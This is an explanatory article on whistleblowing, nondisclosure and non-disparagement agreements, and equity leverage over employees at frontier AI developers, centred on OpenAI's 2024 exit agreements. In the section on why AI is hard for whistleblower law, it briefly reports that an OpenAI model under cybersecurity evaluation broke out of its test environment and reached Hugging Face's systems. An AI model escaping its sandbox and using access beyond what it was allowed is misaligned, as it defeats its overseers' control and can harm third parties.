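# Whistleblowing, Nondisclosure Agreements and Legal Protection for AI Employees

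## Whistleblowing, secrecy contracts and the routes open to an AI employee

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or danger there to someone who may be able to act on it. In the AI industry, potential whistleblowers are mostly current or former employees and contractors of AI developers. Many work or have worked at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Insiders run the safety tests and read the results, so they are often the first to see a danger. Whether they can tell anyone depends on what they signed, how the company pays them and how employment law treats the report they want to make.

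The subject first drew wide public interest in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to accept sweeping secrecy terms or lose equity they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). A few weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to let staff voice concerns about risk. California has since passed a law that protects some AI employees. A federal bill was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

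### What counts as whistleblowing

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) defines whistleblowing as the disclosure by former or current members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or bodies that "may be able to effect action". This covers an employee who resigned last year but not an outside hacker who steals the company's files. Whistleblowers also lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so a chief executive who cancels a risky launch is not one. They can be anonymous, and reporting problems can be part of their job. Near and Miceli count internal auditors, whose employers may require them to report, and by the same reasoning a safety tester who is paid to find problems also qualifies.

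The 1985 definition leaves out danger that has not yet turned into a wrongful practice. Fasterling and Lewis note in *Leaks, Legislation and Freedom of Speech* that the definition used by Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, also covers the risk of wrongdoing. This broader definition suits AI better because AI insiders usually worry about something that has not happened yet.

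Scholars disagree about who has to receive the report. Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a narrow definition: a dissenting act of public accusation that requires disloyalty to the organisation. A textbook resource, Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, allows a recipient inside or outside the organisation, provided the whistleblower is not authorised to contact them, so an engineer who uses the company's own hotline is not a whistleblower. Near and Miceli included internal reports, partly because a report to anyone shows that somebody knows of the wrongdoing and means to stop it, which may be threatening enough. Their definition is more useful for AI because a company can punish an employee for emailing the board as easily as for calling a reporter.

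Leaking differs from whistleblowing but overlaps with it. Fasterling and Lewis describe leaking as giving confidential or unpublished information to somebody else for any motive, including money. They see the main difference as legal, because many countries protect whistleblowers under stated conditions, while leakers often face civil claims and sometimes criminal charges. But Santa Clara University's *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector* reproduces a list of ways to blow the whistle from the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower-support group, that includes leaking evidence of wrongdoing to the media. An employee who gives a reporter proof of a hidden danger is both leaking and whistleblowing, and people tend to choose the word according to whether they approve.

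Dissent is broader still, and includes arguing against a policy that the company is entitled to adopt, however loudly the employee does it. Near and Miceli distinguished whistleblowing from dissent by legitimacy, meaning what an organisation's members and society accept as within its authority, but they conceded that people judge illegitimacy differently. This makes the distinction hard to apply in AI, where insiders and executives argue about whether releasing a powerful model early is a business decision or a wrong done to the public. Readers can therefore disagree about whether the same memo is dissent or whistleblowing.

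In the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, resigning in protest is exit and whistleblowing is voice. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) describes two departures from Google in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's increasing work with the US and Israeli militaries. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, also quit over military work, but by his own account he had filed a formal disclosure in September about a contract clause that barred him from ever criticising the company. That filing was whistleblowing, so he used both voice and exit. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026) offers a reason to stay. It argues that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a dozen can make a company negotiate by threatening to leave together, a threat they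 can no longer make once they have left.

### The terms in the contract and the pay plan

A nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids sharing information the company treats as confidential. Some of that information may be trade secrets, such as a training method, which are valuable because competitors do not know them and which the owner takes reasonable steps to keep hidden. An NDA can cover much more, since the company writes the definition of "confidential" and can include test results in it. The company does have a real interest in secrecy. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, accept that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. But a single document may contain both a trade secret and evidence of danger, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls whistleblower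 protection only a partial solution because trade secrecy is so opaque.

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true or public information. It bars someone from calling the company's published safety policy reckless, which an NDA alone would allow. A release of claims gives up the right to sue over things that have already happened, such as an unfair dismissal. Both can appear in an exit agreement, the papers a company asks a departing employee to sign, often in return for severance pay.

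Employment in the United States is usually at will, meaning either side may end it at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. The employer does not have to give a reason, but an employee who suspects retaliation, meaning dismissal or other harm because of a disclosure, has to show what the reason was.

Much of the pay at AI companies is equity, meaning shares or similar units that vest as the employee earns them under the pay plan. If a grant of 4,000 units vests evenly over four years, an employee has 1,000 vested units after one year and loses the other 3,000 if the company dismisses her then. An employee who makes trouble can expect to risk her unvested equity, but her vested equity ought to be safe. That is why it caused such a stir when Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put his vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, as Sayidali,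 Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

A contract term can silence people even if no court would enforce it, because the threat of a lawsuit may be enough, as Bullock and Arnold point out. IBTimes UK quoted a Google DeepMind employee in Britain as saying, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people." A Google executive had told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, but existing contracts did not change. When people who have not been punished stay silent because they fear punishment, this is called a chilling effect.

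### Whom an insider can tell

Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey that asked US federal employees what would move them to report wrongdoing. About 80% put whether reporting would be effective among the two most important factors, and about 40% chose protection from retaliation. Civil servants of that period are a poor proxy for AI researchers with large equity grants, but these researchers also have to consider what the recipient of a report can do about it and what their employer can do to them.

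A manager, a board member or the staff of the company's official reporting channel can often fix the problem fastest. Reporting internally is also the safest choice under the contract. Fasterling and Lewis observe that a disclosure to higher management cannot breach the common-law duty of confidence, and that reprisals become more likely once a worker has taken a problem outside. But an internal report can also help a company cover the matter up. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) found that OpenAI's whistleblower channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. An employee who has complained internally also becomes the obvious suspect if the story later becomes public.

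A public authority or a legislator may be able to demand documents and question witnesses, which no colleague can do. American agencies rely heavily on whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, had paid them more than $2.2 billion by the time Bullock and Arnold wrote. Whistleblower tips accounted for around 70% of the civil fraud money that the US government recovered from 1987 to 2023, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Both figures come from fields with well-defined offences and money to recover. In AI, there may be no agency with the power, or the engineers, to act on an insider's warning. Her report may also fall outside the statute she was counting on, because protection depends on what is reported and to whom, and the United States has no single federal whistleblower law.

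Outside evaluators are independent organisations that a developer allows to test its models or examine its records. Their staff can understand a technical warning and may be able to check it against the model without making anything public. But evaluators cannot order a company to do anything, and they usually need its permission to work. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees under confidentiality agreements may fear that talking to evaluators is a breach of contract, and recommends that managers spell out what employees should share.

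A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned this sort of contact. The company dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, an organisation that had investigated an OpenAI security incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) prints OpenAI's statement that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that their dismissal had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. If Korbak is right, employees can be dismissed even over contact their employer assigned. OpenAI's account places the limit at how staff handle sensitive material, which an employee may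 have to judge alone in the middle of a technical conversation.

A journalist can publish quickly and put pressure on a company. A careful one will also verify the documents, remove dangerous details and protect the source's name. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that events in AI often move too fast to wait for legislation, and that companies respond to exposure because they fear their own staff will decide they are the bad guys. He advocates such pressure, and his evidence is a track record rather than a controlled comparison. Employees who go to the press have less legal protection than those who go to a regulator. Some countries protect disclosures to the media as a last resort, but the federal AI bill would not cover them. Staying anonymous makes it harder for an employer to punish a source, but she must come forward to claim a whistleblower's protection.

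An insider who goes straight to the public, in a post, an open letter or a book, chooses her own words and reaches everyone at once, but she cannot take them back. Competitors and attackers will see any trade secrets or weaknesses she reveals. Her name is usually on the disclosure, and a non-disparagement clause covers her opinions as well as facts. Transformer reports that after Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published the book *Careless People*, the company used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting it. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts that once an adequate anonymous process exists for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, insiders should try it before going public. Until then, it argues, they should stay free to go public.

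Advice seems to help insiders who are unsure which route suits their case. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew on cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They concluded that whistleblower programmes work better if they advise people who are still deciding, pay rewards, protect whistleblowers, accept anonymous reports and have enough staff and money. Everyone in their sample spoke out, so the study is weaker evidence about what keeps others quiet.

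### Why AI is hard for whistleblower law

A company can hold evidence that a model is dangerous before the public has used it. Bullock and Arnold argue that often the only people able to identify the risks will be those who helped to build the model. Harm can also come before release. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues suggest that an employee might have foreseen this, though no customer could have. Outsiders cannot easily check an employee's warning without internal documents, which the NDA covers.

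The other difficulty is that much of what insiders fear is not against the law. Existing protections generally cover only employees who report violations of law, as Gantt explains in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*. The law also tends to lag behind technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear until the courts ruled.

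The natural fix is to protect reports of danger as well, and US law already does this for many federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cautions that such a danger may be difficult to prove for AI when the risks are hard to determine in advance and experts disagree about them. Sayidali and colleagues are more confident that the standard suits AI, because courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. A proposal in Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* partly avoids the problem by also covering information that a company has violated its public commitments. Whether a company ran a test it had promised is a matter of fact, and establishing it doesn't require forecasting the danger of an untested model. Uncertainty can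 also affect whether employees see a practice as wrongful in the first place. Near and Miceli expected observers to make that judgment more readily when the evidence is unambiguous, and evidence about AI risk rarely is.

A hypothetical case involves both difficulties. A safety tester at a frontier developer in California learns that the company skipped a test it had promised to run on its new model before release. She believes the model could enable a severe cyberattack, but she knows of no law the company has broken.

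## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

If the safety tester had worked at OpenAI and resigned in early 2024, her exit papers would have included a promise never to criticise the company again. She could have lost equity she had already earned if she refused to sign. Piper (2024) made the arrangement public on 17 May 2024 in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Vox published a second report on 22 May, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. By 23 May OpenAI had given up the threat to cancel equity.

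### What OpenAI sent to people who left

OpenAI was a private company worth about $80 billion at the time, and its employees often received most of their expected pay in equity. Tech workers commonly accept a lower starting salary in exchange for equity, Business Insider explains, because it could be worth millions if the company succeeds. Staff assumed that OpenAI could not take back equity once it had vested, just as it could not reclaim salary it had already paid.

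The separation letter contradicted this by requiring anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after only seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative answered that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said the company was "just doing things by the book".

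Besides releasing legal claims, OpenAI's General Release and Separation Agreement contained the non-disparagement clause, which Piper reported would last for the employee's lifetime. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a mid-2024 post, quotes the wording. The employee agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". An employee who broke this promise, or several others in the agreement, became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no stated limit.

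The agreement also barred former employees from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with suppliers, investors and others, but people disagreed about how broadly this applied. According to the post, it covered almost anything that might hurt the company's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, argued that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships. His reading fits the wording better, but it made little difference to former employees who wanted to criticize OpenAI, because the agreement banned disparagement either way.

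The employee also had to keep the agreement secret. According to Piper, even acknowledging that it existed was a violation. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a slightly narrower clause, which covers the "terms and monetary settlement amount", but a former employee could hardly explain why she was keeping quiet without revealing one of the terms.

OpenAI's power over vested equity came from the incorporation papers of the holding company that managed it. Under these papers, former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a general release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", so current employees risked losing theirs if they angered the company enough to be fired. It also had absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer, an organised sale in which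 employees of a private company may sell equity to chosen buyers.

### How the clauses worked together

The threat to their equity gave departing employees a reason to sign a lifelong promise of silence, which few people would sign for nothing. The incorporation papers made keeping the equity conditional only on signing a general release, which sounds routine. But OpenAI decided what went into the release and included the non-disparagement clause, so even an employee who had read the equity terms carefully could be surprised by it when she left.

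The seven-day deadline left little time to find a lawyer, who might have told her that the threat was weak. Most people gave in. Vox describes one former employee who refused the first agreement and sought legal advice. In its later papers, OpenAI no longer threatened to cancel his units, but warned that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Units in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges it, so OpenAI could exclude him from every sale and still say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's equity.

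Once a former employee had sold all her equity, OpenAI could no longer threaten to take it away. But she still risked owing enormous damages if she criticised the company and it sued.

Because the exit agreements were secret, current employees could not easily learn what terms they would face on leaving, and outsiders could mistake former employees' silence for contentment. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling very powerful AI, resigned in May 2024, people speculated for days about the reasons because hardly any former employees were talking. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", but he criticised the company's safety culture later that week.

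It is hard to know how much criticism the agreements prevented. One former employee who had signed, and who later worked at METR, wrote in a comment on the *Canaries* post that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They thought people were kept quiet more by ordinary confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power to make life harder for critics' colleagues, and many researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. This is one person's account, and someone willing to discuss the agreement in public is probably less intimidated than most. Still, it suggests that some people kept quiet for reasons other than protecting their equity.

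### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, a job that included forecasting AI progress. In 2023, according to the NZ Herald, he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement.

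His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI and spared him new confidentiality obligations, but it did not release him from existing ones. When a forum user, simeon_c, suggested that funders of AI safety work might compensate him, Kokotajlo explained that he had signed something when he joined and was "still under confidentiality obligations".

The best figure for the equity at stake is Kokotajlo's own, which was roughly $1.7 million in June 2024, according to the NZ Herald. TIME gave approximately $2 million, and Sayidali and colleagues wrote "nearly $2 million". These larger figures look like rounding, and any figure for units in a private company is an estimate. Kokotajlo had earlier said that the equity was probably about 85% of his family's net worth, and he later clarified that this total included the equity he was giving up. If the equity was worth $1.7 million, the family's total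 was about $2 million and they would have been left with about $300,000.

The accounts also differ on whether Kokotajlo lost the money. Piper wrote on 17 May that he "had to surrender" it, and Kokotajlo spoke of "the equity I gave up". By June the NZ Herald reported only that he had been prepared to forfeit it. A message that OpenAI sent to former employees on 23 May explains the change. It promised not to cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo thought he was giving up the equity when he refused to sign, but under that promise he kept his units, though without a guarantee that he could sell them.

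One commenter in the same forum discussion asked whether the departing employee could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another replied that his independence was worth more than the money, because a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably disqualify someone from leading AI safety work, and especially from policy jobs. That argument is persuasive for someone who wants to advise governments about the company he has just left, but less so for an engineer who plans to change fields.

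### How OpenAI reversed course

OpenAI did not comment in time for the 17 May article. Afterwards, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to OpenAI saw this as a change of policy. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on social media the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", but said OpenAI had never used it and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said the team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee who had signed an old agreement and was worried about it could contact him. His response protected former employees' equity better than their freedom to speak, because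 anyone who wanted to be released had to approach the chief executive they might want to criticise. The offer also did not cover Kokotajlo, who had not signed an agreement.

On 22 May, OpenAI went further and told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and releasing former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The general release therefore did not cover people whose agreements also barred the company from disparaging them, and who may well have negotiated those agreements individually.

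OpenAI sent the message to former staff on 23 May. NBC Los Angeles quotes the company's statement that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the recipient had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees from those clauses.

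Outsiders had trouble checking this. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. The title refers to warrant canaries, which are statements that a company has never received a secret government demand for data. The company can quietly remove the statement if it receives one. The post invited former staff who were free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence stronger evidence that they were still bound. It expressed particular concern about people who had moved into AI policy or safety evaluation, including some in senior government posts, because the public relies on their judgment of companies like OpenAI. One commenter objected that such people already have good reason not to criticise individual companies in public, since they need to appear impartial.

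The count of five is poor evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. One former employee, who had worked there in 2017, said the email released them from the non-disparagement clause but apparently not from the duty to keep the agreement secret, so they said nothing in public until the human resources department gave them permission. Others may have preferred not to post about their release. The reporter who broke the story said that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release all told her later that they had been released, and that she had not heard from anyone the company had left out by mistake.

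The wording of the emails is a better reason for doubt. OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which could leave the contract in place. The former employee who went to METR received an informal email offering release from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, but not from the whole agreement. The employee was unsure of the email's legal effect, because the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both parties. A company would find it awkward to sue someone after sending such an email, but a cautious person would still have wanted a signed release.

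The reversal also left access to tender offers unsettled. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Vox pointed out that the company had not promised to stop excluding from them people who refused to sign or who criticised it.

### Whether OpenAI could have carried out the threat

No one has produced a confirmed case of OpenAI cancelling a former employee's vested equity for refusing to sign. The threat could still have done harm, since the company would never have to cancel any equity if nearly everyone signed. Vox found that most people did sign.

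OpenAI withdrew the threat before a court ruled on it. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", though that does not necessarily make it illegal. The former employee at METR had received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

The agreement's main legal weakness was probably what OpenAI offered in return for signing. A contract generally requires each side to give the other something of value, called consideration. Vox found that OpenAI's consideration was letting the employee keep her vested equity. If she already owned that equity, OpenAI was giving her nothing new. The company could have argued that she had never owned it outright, because the incorporation papers had always made it conditional on a release of legal claims. She could have replied that this condition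 did not entitle the company to demand lifelong silence as well. Her argument looks stronger, but the outcome would have depended on the documents she accepted when she joined and the law governing them.

Even a weak legal position might have been enough for OpenAI, because it could penalize former employees without suing them. Collecting damages for a critical blog post would have meant taking a former employee to court, with terrible publicity, but OpenAI could exclude her from a tender offer without any lawsuit. She would then have had to sue a far richer opponent while most of her wealth was tied up in the units in dispute.

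### What Altman and other executives knew

Altman wrote in his apology that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. (*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the exit agreements to at least 2017. Both dates can be right, because OpenAI was then a non-profit whose staff held no equity, so the earlier agreements could not threaten it.)

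The signatures make these statements harder to accept. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed the separation letter that set out the 60-day condition in plain language. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement with the non-disparagement clause. The incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, carried three signatures, all Altman's. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into those papers without his knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

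Altman's signature proves that he approved the papers, but he may not have read every clause or remembered it a year later, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. He may also have meant that he did not know staff were using the clauses to pressure people who left, and the incorporation papers cannot disprove that. This defence is weaker for Kwon, because the letter he signed was itself the threat. If the team noticed the problem about a month before the story broke, someone at OpenAI knew of it by roughly April 2024. That same spring, a representative was still holding a departing employee to the seven-day deadline. At best, senior executives signed severe terms without paying attention to them.

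Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in April 2025 that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how far he was involved (Fortune, 2025). He made the accusation in a declaration attached to a brief that he and other former employees asked to file in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Futurism, Altman had denied at a company-wide meeting that he knew about the clause, shortly before Vox published the papers he had signed. By Markov's account, then, Altman made the denial to his own staff as well as to the public. The account adds little evidence about what Altman knew, which still has to be inferred from his signatures. Markov had also moved to Anthropic, a competitor. The court refused to accept the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then at hand, so it made no finding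 on whether Markov was right.

Musk's case went to trial in 2026. His lawyer questioned Altman about whether he had a history of deception in business, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports, and Musk's legal team spent considerable time on the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman in 2023. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's complaint was that OpenAI's leaders had let a profit-making business overshadow a charity and had enriched themselves, so the verdict does not establish whether Altman knew about the exit terms when he signed the papers behind them.

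## How shares that cannot be freely sold discourage speech

In May 2024 OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units, but former employees still could not easily sell them. Shares in other private companies are also hard to sell, so an employer keeps some power over an employee's wealth even after she has left.

### From grant to cash

A company usually grants equity when it hires someone. Options let the employee buy shares later at a fixed exercise price. Restricted stock units, or RSUs, are promises to give her shares once she meets certain conditions. Options can become extremely valuable if the company grows. In September 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.91 a share, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Two months later, the company went public at $83 a share.

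The equity then has to vest, which normally takes several years of work, and during this time the company's main power over employees is dismissal. Most of Anthropic's RSUs required both four years of service and a stock-market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Until the company listed, even employees who had completed four years had no shares from these units.

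Some companies can also take back vested equity. OpenAI's old terms allowed it to cancel the equity, and other companies' terms allow them to buy it back. TechCrunch found in 2024 that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, could buy back vested shares within six months of an employee's departure, whatever the reason. If SpaceX had fired the employee "for cause", meaning for misconduct, it could pay $0 for the shares.

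Employees with vested shares in a private company cannot freely turn them into cash, because they need the company's permission to transfer them. Most employees wait for a tender offer, and the company decides when to hold one, who may sell and how much. In late 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity from staff. Fortune (2024) reported that sellers must have received their units more than two years earlier and could sell at most $10 million each. If sellers offered more than SoftBank wanted to buy, current employees took priority over former ones. Anthropic's 2025 buyback was open to current and former staff with at least two years' service. Each person could sell up to 20% of their holdings, with a maximum of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

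Eligibility can also depend on conduct. SpaceX reserved the right to ban past and present employees from tender offers if they committed "an act of dishonesty against the company" or violated its written policies. One former employee told TechCrunch that people often did not know about the dishonesty condition when they signed up. Companies usually have a written policy on confidential information, so under a rule like this, an engineer who gave a reporter evidence of a danger could lose her chance to sell.

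Tax can make a delay in selling shares expensive. A former SpaceX employee complained that a ban from tender offers in effect reduced the value of the shares to zero, "at least for a long time", even though staff had paid thousands of dollars in tax on them.

### Equity at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI originally gave its staff profit participation units, or PPUs. Victor and Woo describe these in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* as essentially rights to the company's future profits. PPUs carried no vote, and OpenAI at first capped the profit they could earn. Unlike options, they had no exercise price.

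In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which OpenAI's *Our structure* describes as a company that must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects. Fortune (2025) called the result a more traditional for-profit corporation. Newer equity grants are RSUs, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide by the wealth adviser Aspiriant, though it still lists PPUs as a distinctive feature of OpenAI's equity. RSUs are more familiar and are often taxed differently, but switching to them does little to reduce OpenAI's leverage over employees while the company remains private.

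Anthropic has used both stock options and restricted stock units. An employee who exercises an option owns shares, which puts her in a stronger position than someone with only a claim on future profits, unless her agreement lets the company buy the shares back, as SpaceX's does.

xAI, Musk's AI company, now belongs to SpaceX, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports. SpaceX's terms are therefore the closest documented guide to xAI's, but they date from before the acquisition and may not govern equity that xAI had already granted.

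### What speaking could cost

Suppose an employee of a private AI company has $2 million in vested equity and $3 million unvested, and is thinking of telling a reporter about a safety test that the company skipped. The numbers here are invented. She sees a 10% chance that the company cancels her vested equity, and a 30% chance that it leaves that equity intact but excludes her from the next sale. She treats exclusion as losing 40% of the vested equity's value, because she might have to wait years for another buyer. She also sees a 50% chance of being dismissed and losing all her unvested equity.

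| What the company might do | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel her vested equity | 10% × $2 million | $200,000 |
| Exclude her from a sale | 30% × 40% × $2 million | $240,000 |
| Dismiss her before the rest vests | 50% × $3 million | $1,500,000 |
| Total | | $1,940,000 |

The unvested equity accounts for 77% of the expected loss because she has more of it and would lose all of it if she were dismissed. Dismissal is also more likely than either move against her vested equity. The chance of cancellation would have to rise from 10% to 63% for the vested equity to contribute as much to the expected loss. The company needs no unusual clause in the equity plan to dismiss her, because most American employers can fire people at will.

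The $1.5 million overstates her expected loss from dismissal if she can find another job that pays in equity. If a competitor would give her $2 million over the same period, dismissal would cost her $1 million. Her expected loss would then fall to $500,000, not much more than the $440,000 at risk in her vested equity.

An employee who has already decided to resign will lose her unvested equity whether or not she speaks, so only the vested part can influence her choice. This explains why OpenAI's exit agreements threatened vested equity.

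An average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome would be. If the risk of dismissal is independent of the risks to her vested equity, she has a 30% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing all $5 million. But a company angry enough to cancel her equity would probably fire her too, so her chance of losing it all is higher than 5%. Someone with a mortgage and few other savings may care more about the chance of losing everything than about the average loss.

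### Why the threat works unused, and grows with the share price

The employee has to decide whether to speak before she knows how the company will react. Even a 1% chance that the company cancels her vested equity is an expected loss of $20,000, and she isn't paid for speaking. Keeping the clause in the contract costs the company nothing.

A company's discretion over who can sell makes the risk of speaking out harder to judge. Under the priority rule in the SoftBank sale, a former employee who could not sell might never learn whether this was because too many people had applied or because the company disliked something she had said. Her former colleagues would also have to guess, and the cautious ones would assume it was because of what she had said. A former SpaceX employee told TechCrunch that SpaceX's terms "keep everyone under their control, even if they have left the company".

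When the company's valuation rises, an employee has more to lose by speaking, even if the terms stay the same. If the share price in the example triples, her expected loss rises from $1.94 million to $5.82 million, while her warning is worth no more to the public. Finding another job also protects her less, because a competitor that might have matched the $3 million she stood to earn at the old price has less reason to match the $9 million her unvested equity is now worth.

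These increases have been enormous at AI companies. Anthropic's valuation rose from less than $20 billion to $965 billion in about two years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* reports that early OpenAI grants have risen more than a hundredfold in value.

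Exclusion from a sale can be harmless, though, if the price keeps rising. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic completed a tender offer at $25.91 a share in April 2026. Anyone who missed it and kept their shares saw them priced at more than three times as much in November. Exclusion hurts most when the holder needs cash, the price later falls or the company never goes public.

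### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering of about $81 billion. SpaceX had listed in June. OpenAI was still private at the start of December, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company now expected to list in the first half of 2027. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially in June, saying that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company".

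OpenAI's staff still depend on the company to organise share sales. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of equity, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought roughly $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*.

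Once a company is listed and any initial restrictions end, it no longer controls who may sell, so a former employee can sell her shares on the exchange whatever she has said about the company. In the worked example, this would eliminate the $240,000 expected loss from exclusion. If the company could also no longer cancel her vested shares, that would eliminate another $200,000. But the $1.5 million risk to her unvested equity would remain. According to The Business Times, about $46 billion of the $119 billion in paper gains on Anthropic employees' options had not yet vested on 30 September, excluding RSUs. A listing does, however, give employees some federal whistleblower protections.

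Shareholders usually also agree not to sell for a fixed period after the listing, known as a lock-up. At Anthropic, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* notes that the early releases cover both current and former employees, and that other restrictions ease in stages during 2027.

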